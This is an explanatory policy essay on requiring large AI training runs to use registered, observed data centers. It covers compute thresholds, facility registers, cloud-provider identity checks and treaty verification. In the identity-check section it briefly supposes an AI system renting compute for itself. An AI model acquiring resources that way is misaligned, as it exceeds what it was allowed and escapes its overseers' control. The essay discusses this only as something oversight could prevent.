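# Requiring large AI training runs to pass through registered and observed data centers

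## What a compute checkpoint is

A compute checkpoint is a registered data center where a public authority or the company operating the site can observe AI training runs. Under the proposed rule, developers could carry out training runs above a set size only in these data centers. "Compute" means the computing work used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A training run is the process, often lasting months, in which a model learns from data on many linked chips. No complete system of this kind appears to be in force anywhere. Some of its parts are already ordinary business practice, governments have legislated for a few more, and the rest has only been proposed.

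Engineers already use "checkpoint" to mean a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved partway through a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs, uses the word in this sense. Saved copies matter when an inspector checks a run, so the two senses are likely to be confused. Shavit's other term, "weight snapshot", is a safer name for the copy, and "checkpoint" can then refer to the place. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) already uses the word in a similar way, saying that where a regulation applies above some amount of compute, the firm supplying the compute can act as a "natural checkpoint".

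A compute checkpoint is comparable to a port of entry, a place designated by law where people or goods entering a country must be presented for inspection. In both cases, bypassing the designated place is itself a violation, regardless of what was carried or computed. It is much less clear whether the comparison holds for the inspection itself, because an officer cannot simply open a computation and look inside.

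### One run, from registration to clearance

A developer might want to train a language model on 30,000 chips for 90 days in a cloud company's data center. The cloud company would already have registered the site's location, owner, and number of chips. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, includes a similar requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending the plan, data centers that host AI chips would register with the government and submit to inspections. Those that train models would also publish basic facts such as the size of their runs.

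When the developer asks to rent the chips, the cloud company first establishes who the customer is and who ultimately controls it, as banks have long done through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The developer then declares what it will train and roughly how much compute the run will take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, comes closest to an official description of this step. In its model, the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the compute provider verifies the notice before granting access. The scientists judge the arrangement technologically feasible but do not address its politics.

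Once training starts, the cloud provider can monitor the run without reading the developer's code or data. It knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, because it bills for them, and it has basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate the compute it used. It doesn't show which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. When the run ends, someone compares the provider's record with the developer's declaration. If they match, the authority clears the run. If the chips did twice the declared work, or were used for training when the developer had declared inference (running a finished model to produce outputs), the provider flags the job. It may then report the customer to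 a regulator, cut off its access, or both.

Cloud companies already meter and bill for computing routinely. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed them to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A general requirement to declare a training run and wait for permission is still only a proposal.

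### Chips, clusters and who owns them

Training uses more compute than any other part of developing a model. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the amount depends on how many weights the model has, how much data it learns from and how many times it goes over that data, among other things. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors specialized for the job. Nvidia's H100, a well-known example, costs about $40,000. According to Shavit, such chips differ from the ones in a gaming computer mainly in how fast they can pass data to one another. That speed matters because the chips work together to calculate a small correction to the weights, share their results, and repeat the process thousands or millions of times.

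A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. Distance slows communication between chips, so developers normally keep a cluster in one data center, a facility that supplies power, cooling and network connections. Decentralized training runs remain far smaller than frontier runs. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The proposal depends on large runs being concentrated in this way, because if developers could spread them across many places, there would be no single site to register and observe.

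Most developers cannot afford to build at this scale, so they rent chips remotely from a cloud company. The largest cloud and data center operators, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But some of these firms are also leading AI developers, and Meta supplies compute mainly to itself. This is a problem for a scheme borrowed from banking, which assumes that the bank and its client have different interests. When Google trains its own model on its own chips, no outside company controls access to them.

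Egan and Heim left in-house computing for further research. A year later, Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape oversight by labeling its use internal. This must be right, since an exemption would let out several of the developers the rule is most meant to cover. But a developer-owned site still has no outside party to observe the run, so the authority must either observe it itself or appoint somebody who can.

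### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Compute requires physical machines. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a handful of firms control its supply.

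A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. The buildings are easier to detect than the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for big sites with a public trail, and a government with inspectors and subpoenas should do better. Even so, the 15% figure suggests that not all data centers are easy for the public to find.

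Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them. A cloud company keeps this control when it rents out chips, because it can shut off access at any time. An exporting country cannot recall a chip it has sold, as Egan and Heim point out.

The amount of compute a run uses is easy to determine because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into operations. The imagined run uses 30,000 chips for 90 days, or 64.8 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that capacity, the total is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which an authority can compare with a legal threshold.

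The supply chain for advanced AI chips is highly concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Because there are so few factories, an authority could count chips as they leave, before they reach a data center, and ask where each one went.

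None of the four shows what a run is for. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A rule about compute regulates runs by size, so it protects people only as long as larger runs are more dangerous. Researchers disagree about how long that will last. Better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same compute, and some narrow models may be dangerous while needing very little of it.

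Timing may be a stronger argument for a compute checkpoint than any of the four properties alone. Training is the last stage at which a frontier model depends on something large, expensive and fixed in place. Once the weights exist, they are information that people can copy without leaving a trace and run on consumer hardware, so a checkpoint has to be at the training stage.

### Is the declaration true, and is it complete?

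Any system built on declarations has to establish whether developers use their declared compute as they say they do, and whether there is other use that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits each of these questions in two. Discussions usually call the party under inspection the prover and the inspecting party the verifier.

| Question | What the verifier must establish | How the imagined developer could cheat |
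|---|---|---|
| Is the declared use true? | The model and its outputs came from the computation declared | It declares one run and carries out another |
| Is the declared use true? | The declared model, data and code have the properties the rule requires | It trains on data the rule forbids |
| Is there undeclared use? | Declarations account for all the work done in known data centers | It trains a second model on chips declared for inference |
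| Is there undeclared use? | Nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered stock of chips | It trains in an unregistered warehouse |

A checkpoint can help with the first three rows and is nearly useless for the fourth. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, excludes hidden facilities from its scope. In its method, the verifier takes a timestamped fingerprint of all the data traffic entering and leaving a data center. On request, the prover must later show that its declared jobs correspond to that traffic. A mismatch would point to undeclared work inside the building.

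Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently, into preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements, which include different parts of a compute checkpoint. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four would have an authority approve training before it starts, two include KYC for compute providers, and only one would gather chips into monitored facilities. None combines approval, KYC and monitored facilities.

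### Overseeing firms and checking rival states

How good the answers must be depends on whether a government is supervising companies on its own territory or states are checking each other. Shavit separates these cases as domestic and international oversight.

A domestic regulator can demand records and bring civil or criminal penalties against a firm that falsifies them. The cloud company and the developer's staff are subject to the same law. Evidence that is good but not conclusive, such as billing records backed by occasional audits, may be enough, because a lie discovered two years later can still be punished. Governments already rely on airlines and banks in this way to verify customers' identities and keep records on them.

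Most of that is missing between rivals, because the prover may be a state that controls the building, the courts and the engineers. Shavit assumes that the prover would gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit also wants a design that can withstand government hackers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that both sides would need to audit hardware and software for back doors. Expert estimates for building chip-level verification that states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

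*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, works through a treaty version of the checkpoint. The United States and China would prohibit any training run above a set size on covered chips unless the party declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. The article draws on a discouraging precedent, the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. On this reading, the required strength of proof is partly a political choice about how much doubt a government will accept, and better instruments can make agreement harder because they also expose more secrets.

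### How the idea developed

The proposal draws on two earlier designs, which differ on whether a checkpoint is needed. Shavit's 2023 design comes from arms control and is modeled on nuclear safeguards. Chips would log occasional weight snapshots, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would show that its training records account for what the inspectors found. Runs would not have to pass through a particular checkpoint, as long as someone tracked the chips. Egan and Heim, writing the same year, started from banking. They made the cloud company the checkpoint and had it identify customers above a threshold. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded the company's job to four roles: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

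Later work focused more on treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centers, grouped by how much cooperation or special hardware each needs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. They warned that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was somewhat more optimistic, suggesting that with serious effort, rules on AI development in data centers could be verifiable within a few years. By November 2025 there was a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would cap the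 size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use.

The idea has since entered policy debate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the December survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that verification tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off.

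## Which training runs and facilities are covered

The imagined run of 30,000 chips for 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed, uses about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but slightly below the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI law. At 45% of peak speed, the run would pass both thresholds. Whether a run has to use a registered data center can therefore depend on how someone calculates its size, as well as on the threshold legislators choose.

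### Calculating the size of a run

One method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The other method starts from the model:

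compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

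The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods. For a checkpoint, the hardware method has the advantage that a cloud company can apply it without knowing anything about the model. But it is sensitive to its assumptions, as a widely useful example shows. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, at 34% utilization, takes about 60,000 H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for numbers stored in 16 bits. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the sum is:

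10^26 ÷ (7.776 × 10^6 × 0.34 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 38,000 chips

Both estimates use the same total, time and utilization, so they must differ in peak speed. The estimate of 60,000 chips implies a peak of about 630 teraFLOP/s per chip. Heim and colleagues give no peak speed in the footnote containing the estimate, and 630 is not a standard rating for the H100. It is roughly twice the 312 teraFLOP/s that *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) lists for the A100, the previous generation of chip. Heim and colleagues may have assumed that the H100 was twice as fast, but this is a guess.

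The number of chips needed also depends on the number format, because chips work faster when each number takes up fewer bits. According to the same study, the H100 runs at about 2,000 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. A developer who trained in 8 bits at the same utilization would need only about 19,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations, so a site half the size could perform the same number of operations.

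Utilization is the hardest term for an outsider to guess. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% when estimating how large a cluster past training runs needed. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives measured values from a run on up to 512 chips. Utilization averaged about 21% in the main training phase, peaked at 31%, and stayed well below 10% in the later phases that refine a model's behavior. An authority that assumed 40% would have estimated the main phase at nearly twice its actual compute. The developers calculated a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any threshold for frontier models, so the error would not matter for this run, but it could put a run near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

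### Thresholds for runs and thresholds for buildings

A run threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model, while a facility threshold applies to a site's computing capacity, whether or not anyone is training there. The revoked Executive Order 14110 contained both. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the order also covered clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition distinguishes chips that can work together on one model from a building full of loosely connected machines.

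Performing 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format, or about 50,000 in 8-bit. Such a site would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full utilization, or in 34 days at 34% utilization.

The 38,000 H100s that can complete a 10^26 run in 90 days have a combined peak of about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the facility threshold. The order would therefore have required the developer to report the run without requiring anyone to report the building. That gap was tolerable in a scheme built on developers' reports, but it would be a serious flaw in a checkpoint, where the building has to be on the register before the run starts. An authority could close it by deriving the facility threshold from the run threshold. If it thinks a developer might spend 180 days on a run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, it should register every site above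 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 16,000 H100s.

A developer could also stay under a threshold based only on total operations by splitting a run among cloud companies. Suppose it trains for 30 days with each of three companies, carrying a snapshot of the model's weights from one to the next. Each company counts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so none sees the full 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example, the developer uses 38,000 H100s at each company, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a rate threshold would flag it immediately.

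A rate threshold doesn't work alone either. A developer who rents a quarter as many chips for a year instead of three months can do the same total computation at a rate that looks unremarkable. If a developer splits a run evenly among three providers, each provider sees only a third of the rate. The rule needs thresholds for both rate and total computation, and someone must combine the records of different providers, which is itself a detection problem.

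### The thresholds now in law

The EU has the most developed threshold in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold as technology changes.

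These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the act in 2026, but the postponements listed in the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), apply to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law.

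The law also has a lower tier for general-purpose models. The Commission normally places a model in this tier if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its guidelines give examples of models that fall outside the tier despite using ten times that much compute, including ones that only play chess or predict the weather. This exemption is sensible in a law about models, but it would be awkward to apply at data centers, because a cloud company can count the chips a customer wants but has to take the customer's word for what they will be used for.

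In the United States, state laws now set the thresholds. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law is secure, because a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

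Executive Order 14110 also had a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that by July 2024 one model had probably crossed it, while no model had officially reached the general threshold of 10^26. The biological threshold was set lower out of concern that a narrow model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute. This threshold would be very hard to enforce through registered data centers, because 38 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 90 days.

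The table converts each threshold into hardware, assuming H100s at their 16-bit speed and 34% utilization. The largest figure comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes prohibiting training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring registration above 10^25.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Time at a site rated at 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
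| 10^23 | EU test for general-purpose models; revoked US threshold for biological models | 38 | 49 minutes |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 3,800 | 3.4 days |
| 10^26 | SB 53; RAISE Act; revoked US order | 38,000 | 34 days |
| 10^27 | Proposed cap on training | 380,000 | 340 days |

None of these laws requires training to take place in a particular location. The EU's rules apply when a company places a model on the European market, so they cover a model trained in Texas and sold in France. A checkpoint would instead cover runs on chips in the country that imposed it, even if the developer never released the model, but it would miss runs abroad unless another government had the same rule. The existing laws also rely on developers to calculate their own figures. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

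### What a facility register would record

The nearest legal precedent for a register is the revoked US order. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required reports of the "acquisition, development, or possession" of large clusters, including their existence, location and total computing power. Because possession alone triggered the duty, developers had to report clusters they built for their own use, as cloud companies did. A checkpoint's register should also include developer-owned sites.

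But the register would need more detail than the order asked for. It should name both the owner of the chips and the operator of the building, because they may be different companies, and inspectors need to know who can let them in and who can shut off the machines. It should also list the chips by model as well as number, because models differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of the research group's findings, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A register that counted each TPU as one H100 would have understated that power by a factor of 2.5.

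The register should also record the speed and layout of the network links, which determine how many of the chips can work on one model. The authority can use the site's power supply as a rough check on the rest of the entry. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 38,000 of them need about 27 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. If an operator declares 5,000 chips but has contracted for 60 megawatts, the authority should ask what the remaining power is for. The operator would have to update the entry whenever it added chips, because a site can cross the threshold without any new construction.

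Military sites are the hardest to cover. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a domestic checkpoint could have a similar exemption or a classified register. Neither would be enough for a treaty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let anyone track them. Even a state with no chips at such sites would have trouble proving it to a rival without opening its bases. A small exemption would still matter, since one base with 38,000 H100s could train a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in three months.

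Most of the relevant computing power is in relatively few places. Barnett notes that large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. In early 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the United States and China agreed to register only the largest sites, the list could be almost entirely American. A threshold low enough to cover sites in both countries would bring in many more, and their number is growing fast. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that one quarter could equip about 50 sites, each able to train a 10^26 model in 90 days.

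### How thresholds go out of date

The compute used by frontier developers has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Some researchers have therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end.

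Which trend matters more depends on the threshold's purpose. Legislators should raise it if they want to watch whoever is at the frontier, and lower it if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. The case for a checkpoint rests mostly on danger, so I expect pressure to lower the threshold. Each tenfold cut would make the smallest site that must register ten times smaller.

Lowering the threshold works only for a while. Barnett points out that compute regulation would probably be infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. To delay this, Barnett would restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, a step far more intrusive than registering data centers.

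In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Both estimates are based on the price of running finished models, which also reflects competition and profit margins, so neither measures how fast training is getting cheaper. They are more relevant to whether developers can use a model heavily instead of doing a larger training run.

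Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more immediate problem. The small model can inherit much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU's guidelines count the original model's compute as well, and *Keep the Future Human* proposes the same approach. Under such a rule, a 10^24 run that learns from a 10^26 model counts as slightly more than 10^26. The rule depends on the developer disclosing the distillation, because the cloud company sees only a 10^24 run and cannot tell from the chips which model produced the training data.

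The formula based on parameters and training tokens fits reinforcement learning poorly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Chip-hours are a better guide if the authority allows for low utilization. Reinforcement learning may also happen months after the original run, at another site or company. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, that allows about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training without those duties, more than three times the EU's own threshold for systemic risk. A data center requirement that copied this rule would exempt a 90-day job on nearly 13,000 H100s.

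A developer can get better results from a model without extra training by having it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 operations of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with heavier inference. None of the training thresholds listed in the paper applies to inference.

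Facility thresholds work better here, because a building's capacity is the same whatever its chips are doing. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that are already under observation. *Keep the Future Human* would go further and cap inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, the same rate that the revoked US order used for clusters. The protection is still limited, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run a copy of it.

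### Regulating firms instead of runs

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A company might be covered once its annual spending on AI research and development passed a threshold. Its duties would then apply to everything it does, including distillation, reinforcement learning and the use of unreleased models inside the firm, so it would gain nothing by keeping a run just under 10^26 operations or splitting it. This approach avoids most of the counting problems above and suits an industry in which a few very large companies do most frontier development.

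Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that they never meant the number to measure danger precisely. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and needs regular updating. It is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, an authority can verify it afterwards, and small companies and universities stay out of scope. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Ansari, who is more critical of the thresholds, still considers them useful for deciding which models need a closer look.

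A checkpoint has reason to keep compute as its first filter because every developer needs chips in a building. A test based on spending or revenue will identify Google, but it may miss a state laboratory, a new company with rich investors and no sales, or a group working through shell companies. The two tests can also be combined, as in SB 53, which uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A checkpoint could register every facility above a set capacity, whoever uses it, and require the largest developers to declare their smaller runs as well.

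## Identity checks, declarations and permission to start

A covered run starts with an order for chips, such as the 30,000 H100s for 90 days in the earlier example. The cloud company has to complete its checks before it switches the chips on. The United States has proposed or enacted some of these checks, but almost entirely for foreign customers, and none of them applies to an American company training a model in Virginia.

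### From order to access

Egan and Heim would have the provider check a company's identity first. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the names, birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers of the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would then check these details against government registries. Egan and Heim expect this to be fairly easy, because companies already give their banks the same information.

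The 25% ownership test is easy to apply, but companies can easily avoid it. If five investors each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the threshold, so the provider has to find out who controls the company, which may depend on a loan agreement that isn't in any registry. Egan and Heim add that identity checks could stop an AI system from renting compute for itself, because every customer would have to be a legitimate legal entity.

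Egan and Heim would have the customer declare only its purpose in general terms and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom it sublets the chips. A checkpoint would also need the size and dates of the run. The developer should give the size in chips and days as well as in operations, because the provider can compare chips and days with the order. The number of operations depends on utilization, so a developer could honestly declare a figure just under California's threshold and still cross it if its engineers achieved higher utilization than expected. At full speed, the imagined run's chips could perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations. The authority could avoid this problem by requiring a declaration for any order large enough to cross the threshold.

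Before the run begins, the provider can do little to check its stated purpose. Egan and Heim point out that the customer's order generally specifies the type of cluster, its networking and the number of chip-hours, which tend to differ by purpose. A customer who orders 30,000 chips on one very fast network, and says they are for answering questions from separate users, should have to explain why that use needs such a network. Beyond such checks, the provider has to rely on what the customer says. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

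The last step is to confirm that the authority knows about the run. The authority could issue a reference number for each declaration, and the provider could refuse to start the cluster without one. Access would then cover the declared chips and dates, and a customer who wanted 10,000 more chips on day 40 would have to amend the declaration.

The provider also needs a rule for customers whose identity it cannot yet verify. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring one in 2024, in a regulation that the AGORA archive lists as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Providers would have had to set out when they would refuse an account, when they would close one, and what a customer could do before being verified, perhaps with restricted access or closer monitoring. For a large cluster, restricted access might mean a few hundred chips for testing code.

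### Notification, registration and licensing

How much power the authority has at that last step depends on the kind of permission the law requires.

| Arrangement | What the developer needs | Who can stop the run before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Proof that it has told the authority about the run | The provider, if the proof is missing; the authority, only if another law lets it |
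| Registration | A current entry on a list of developers | The provider, if the developer is not listed; the authority, by refusing or removing the entry |
| Licensing | Approval for this particular run | The authority, by refusing or failing to answer; the provider must then withhold the chips |

Notification informs officials without requiring their approval, so they need a separate power to act on a notice that alarms them. *Executive Order 13984* (2021), for example, lets the Commerce Department prohibit or restrict cloud accounts held by certain foreign persons. But the department must first consult other agencies and find reasonable grounds, such as a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. A 90-day training run could easily finish before the department completes these steps.

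Under licensing, a run cannot start until officials approve it, so an overworked office can block it by not acting. Delay is expensive because the chips lose value while they sit idle. At $40,000 each, 30,000 H100s cost $1.2 billion. If they lose their value evenly over four years, the loss is about $820,000 a day, and a 30-day wait would cost about $25 million unless the provider could rent the chips to someone else in the meantime.

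Officials would also have no model to test yet, so they would have to judge the developer's security, its record and its plans for testing during the run. Egan and Heim similarly suggest that if the government made safe-development and cybersecurity standards mandatory, providers could use KYC checks to confirm that a customer met them before giving it access. Most of these facts concern the company and change little from one run to the next, which is a good argument for registering developers once and requiring individual licenses only for runs much larger than any before.

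Notification with a waiting period would be a compromise. Under US merger law, for example, companies report a large merger and then wait, usually 30 days, while regulators decide whether to object. A developer could file its notice while it was still negotiating for the chips, so the chips need not sit idle during the wait.

### What the scheme takes from banking

Most of these checks come from the rules against money laundering. American banks have to identify their customers and the customers' beneficial owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim propose similar duties for firms that supply compute above a threshold.

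Closer checks on risky customers, which banks call enhanced due diligence, might include asking where a company's money came from or whether its directors have ties to a country of concern. Egan and Heim's warning signs also include a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models. That sign would help little at the frontier, because honest developers there also keep setting new records for compute use.

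A provider should track each customer's running total of operations and start the checks before it reaches the threshold, as Egan and Heim recommend. Alerts at fixed fractions of the threshold would be one way to do this. The imagined run performs about 10^24 operations a day, so with a threshold of 10^26 it would set off a 10% alert on day 10 and a 50% alert on day 50. It ends on day 90 at about 90%. If the customer then extended the contract by two weeks, the run would cross the threshold, and a provider that had waited until then to check the customer's identity would be doing so when the model was nearly finished.

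Banks file suspicious-activity reports when a transaction looks wrong, even if they can't prove a crime. A similar report for compute might cover a customer whose declared inference job looks like training, or one who keeps asking for more chips than the stated project needs.

Customers will adapt to any published threshold. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across several days or accounts, which is now a crime known as structuring. Developers could do the same with compute by moving a run from one cloud company to the next. Splitting a run among several sites at once would be harder than splitting deposits, because small clusters in different cities are less useful for training than a single cluster of the same total size.

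A single provider can look for one customer posing as several, and Egan and Heim think providers probably already do this to enforce their own terms. Pooling records across providers is harder, because US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. Providers could also send their records to the authority for matching. A suitable unit for those records is the total AI compute that one actor uses over time, which the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* calls a "compute quota". Governments could write a limit on it into export licenses.

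The history of banking suggests that the scheme might start slowly. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A compute scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers. But banks can spot unusual activity by comparing each customer with a great many others, which a cloud company with five frontier developers as customers could not do.

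### When the provider is also the developer

When a company such as Google trains on its own chips, the identity check is trivial, and at every later step the company is reporting on itself. Refusing itself access would delay its own product. A rule written for cloud accounts may not apply. The 2024 Commerce proposal defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, and a company needs no contract to use its own data center.

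Close partnerships create a milder version of this problem. Heim and colleagues give the examples of OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google. A provider that depends heavily on one developer's business has a reason to be lenient with that developer.

A provider that competes with its customer may be strict enough in its checks, but the customer has reason not to trust it with confidential details. The order already shows how many chips the customer wants and for how long. A full declaration might also reveal the model's purpose and how much training has taken place elsewhere, which would be useful to a competitor. The customer could send those details only to the authority and give the provider the reference number.

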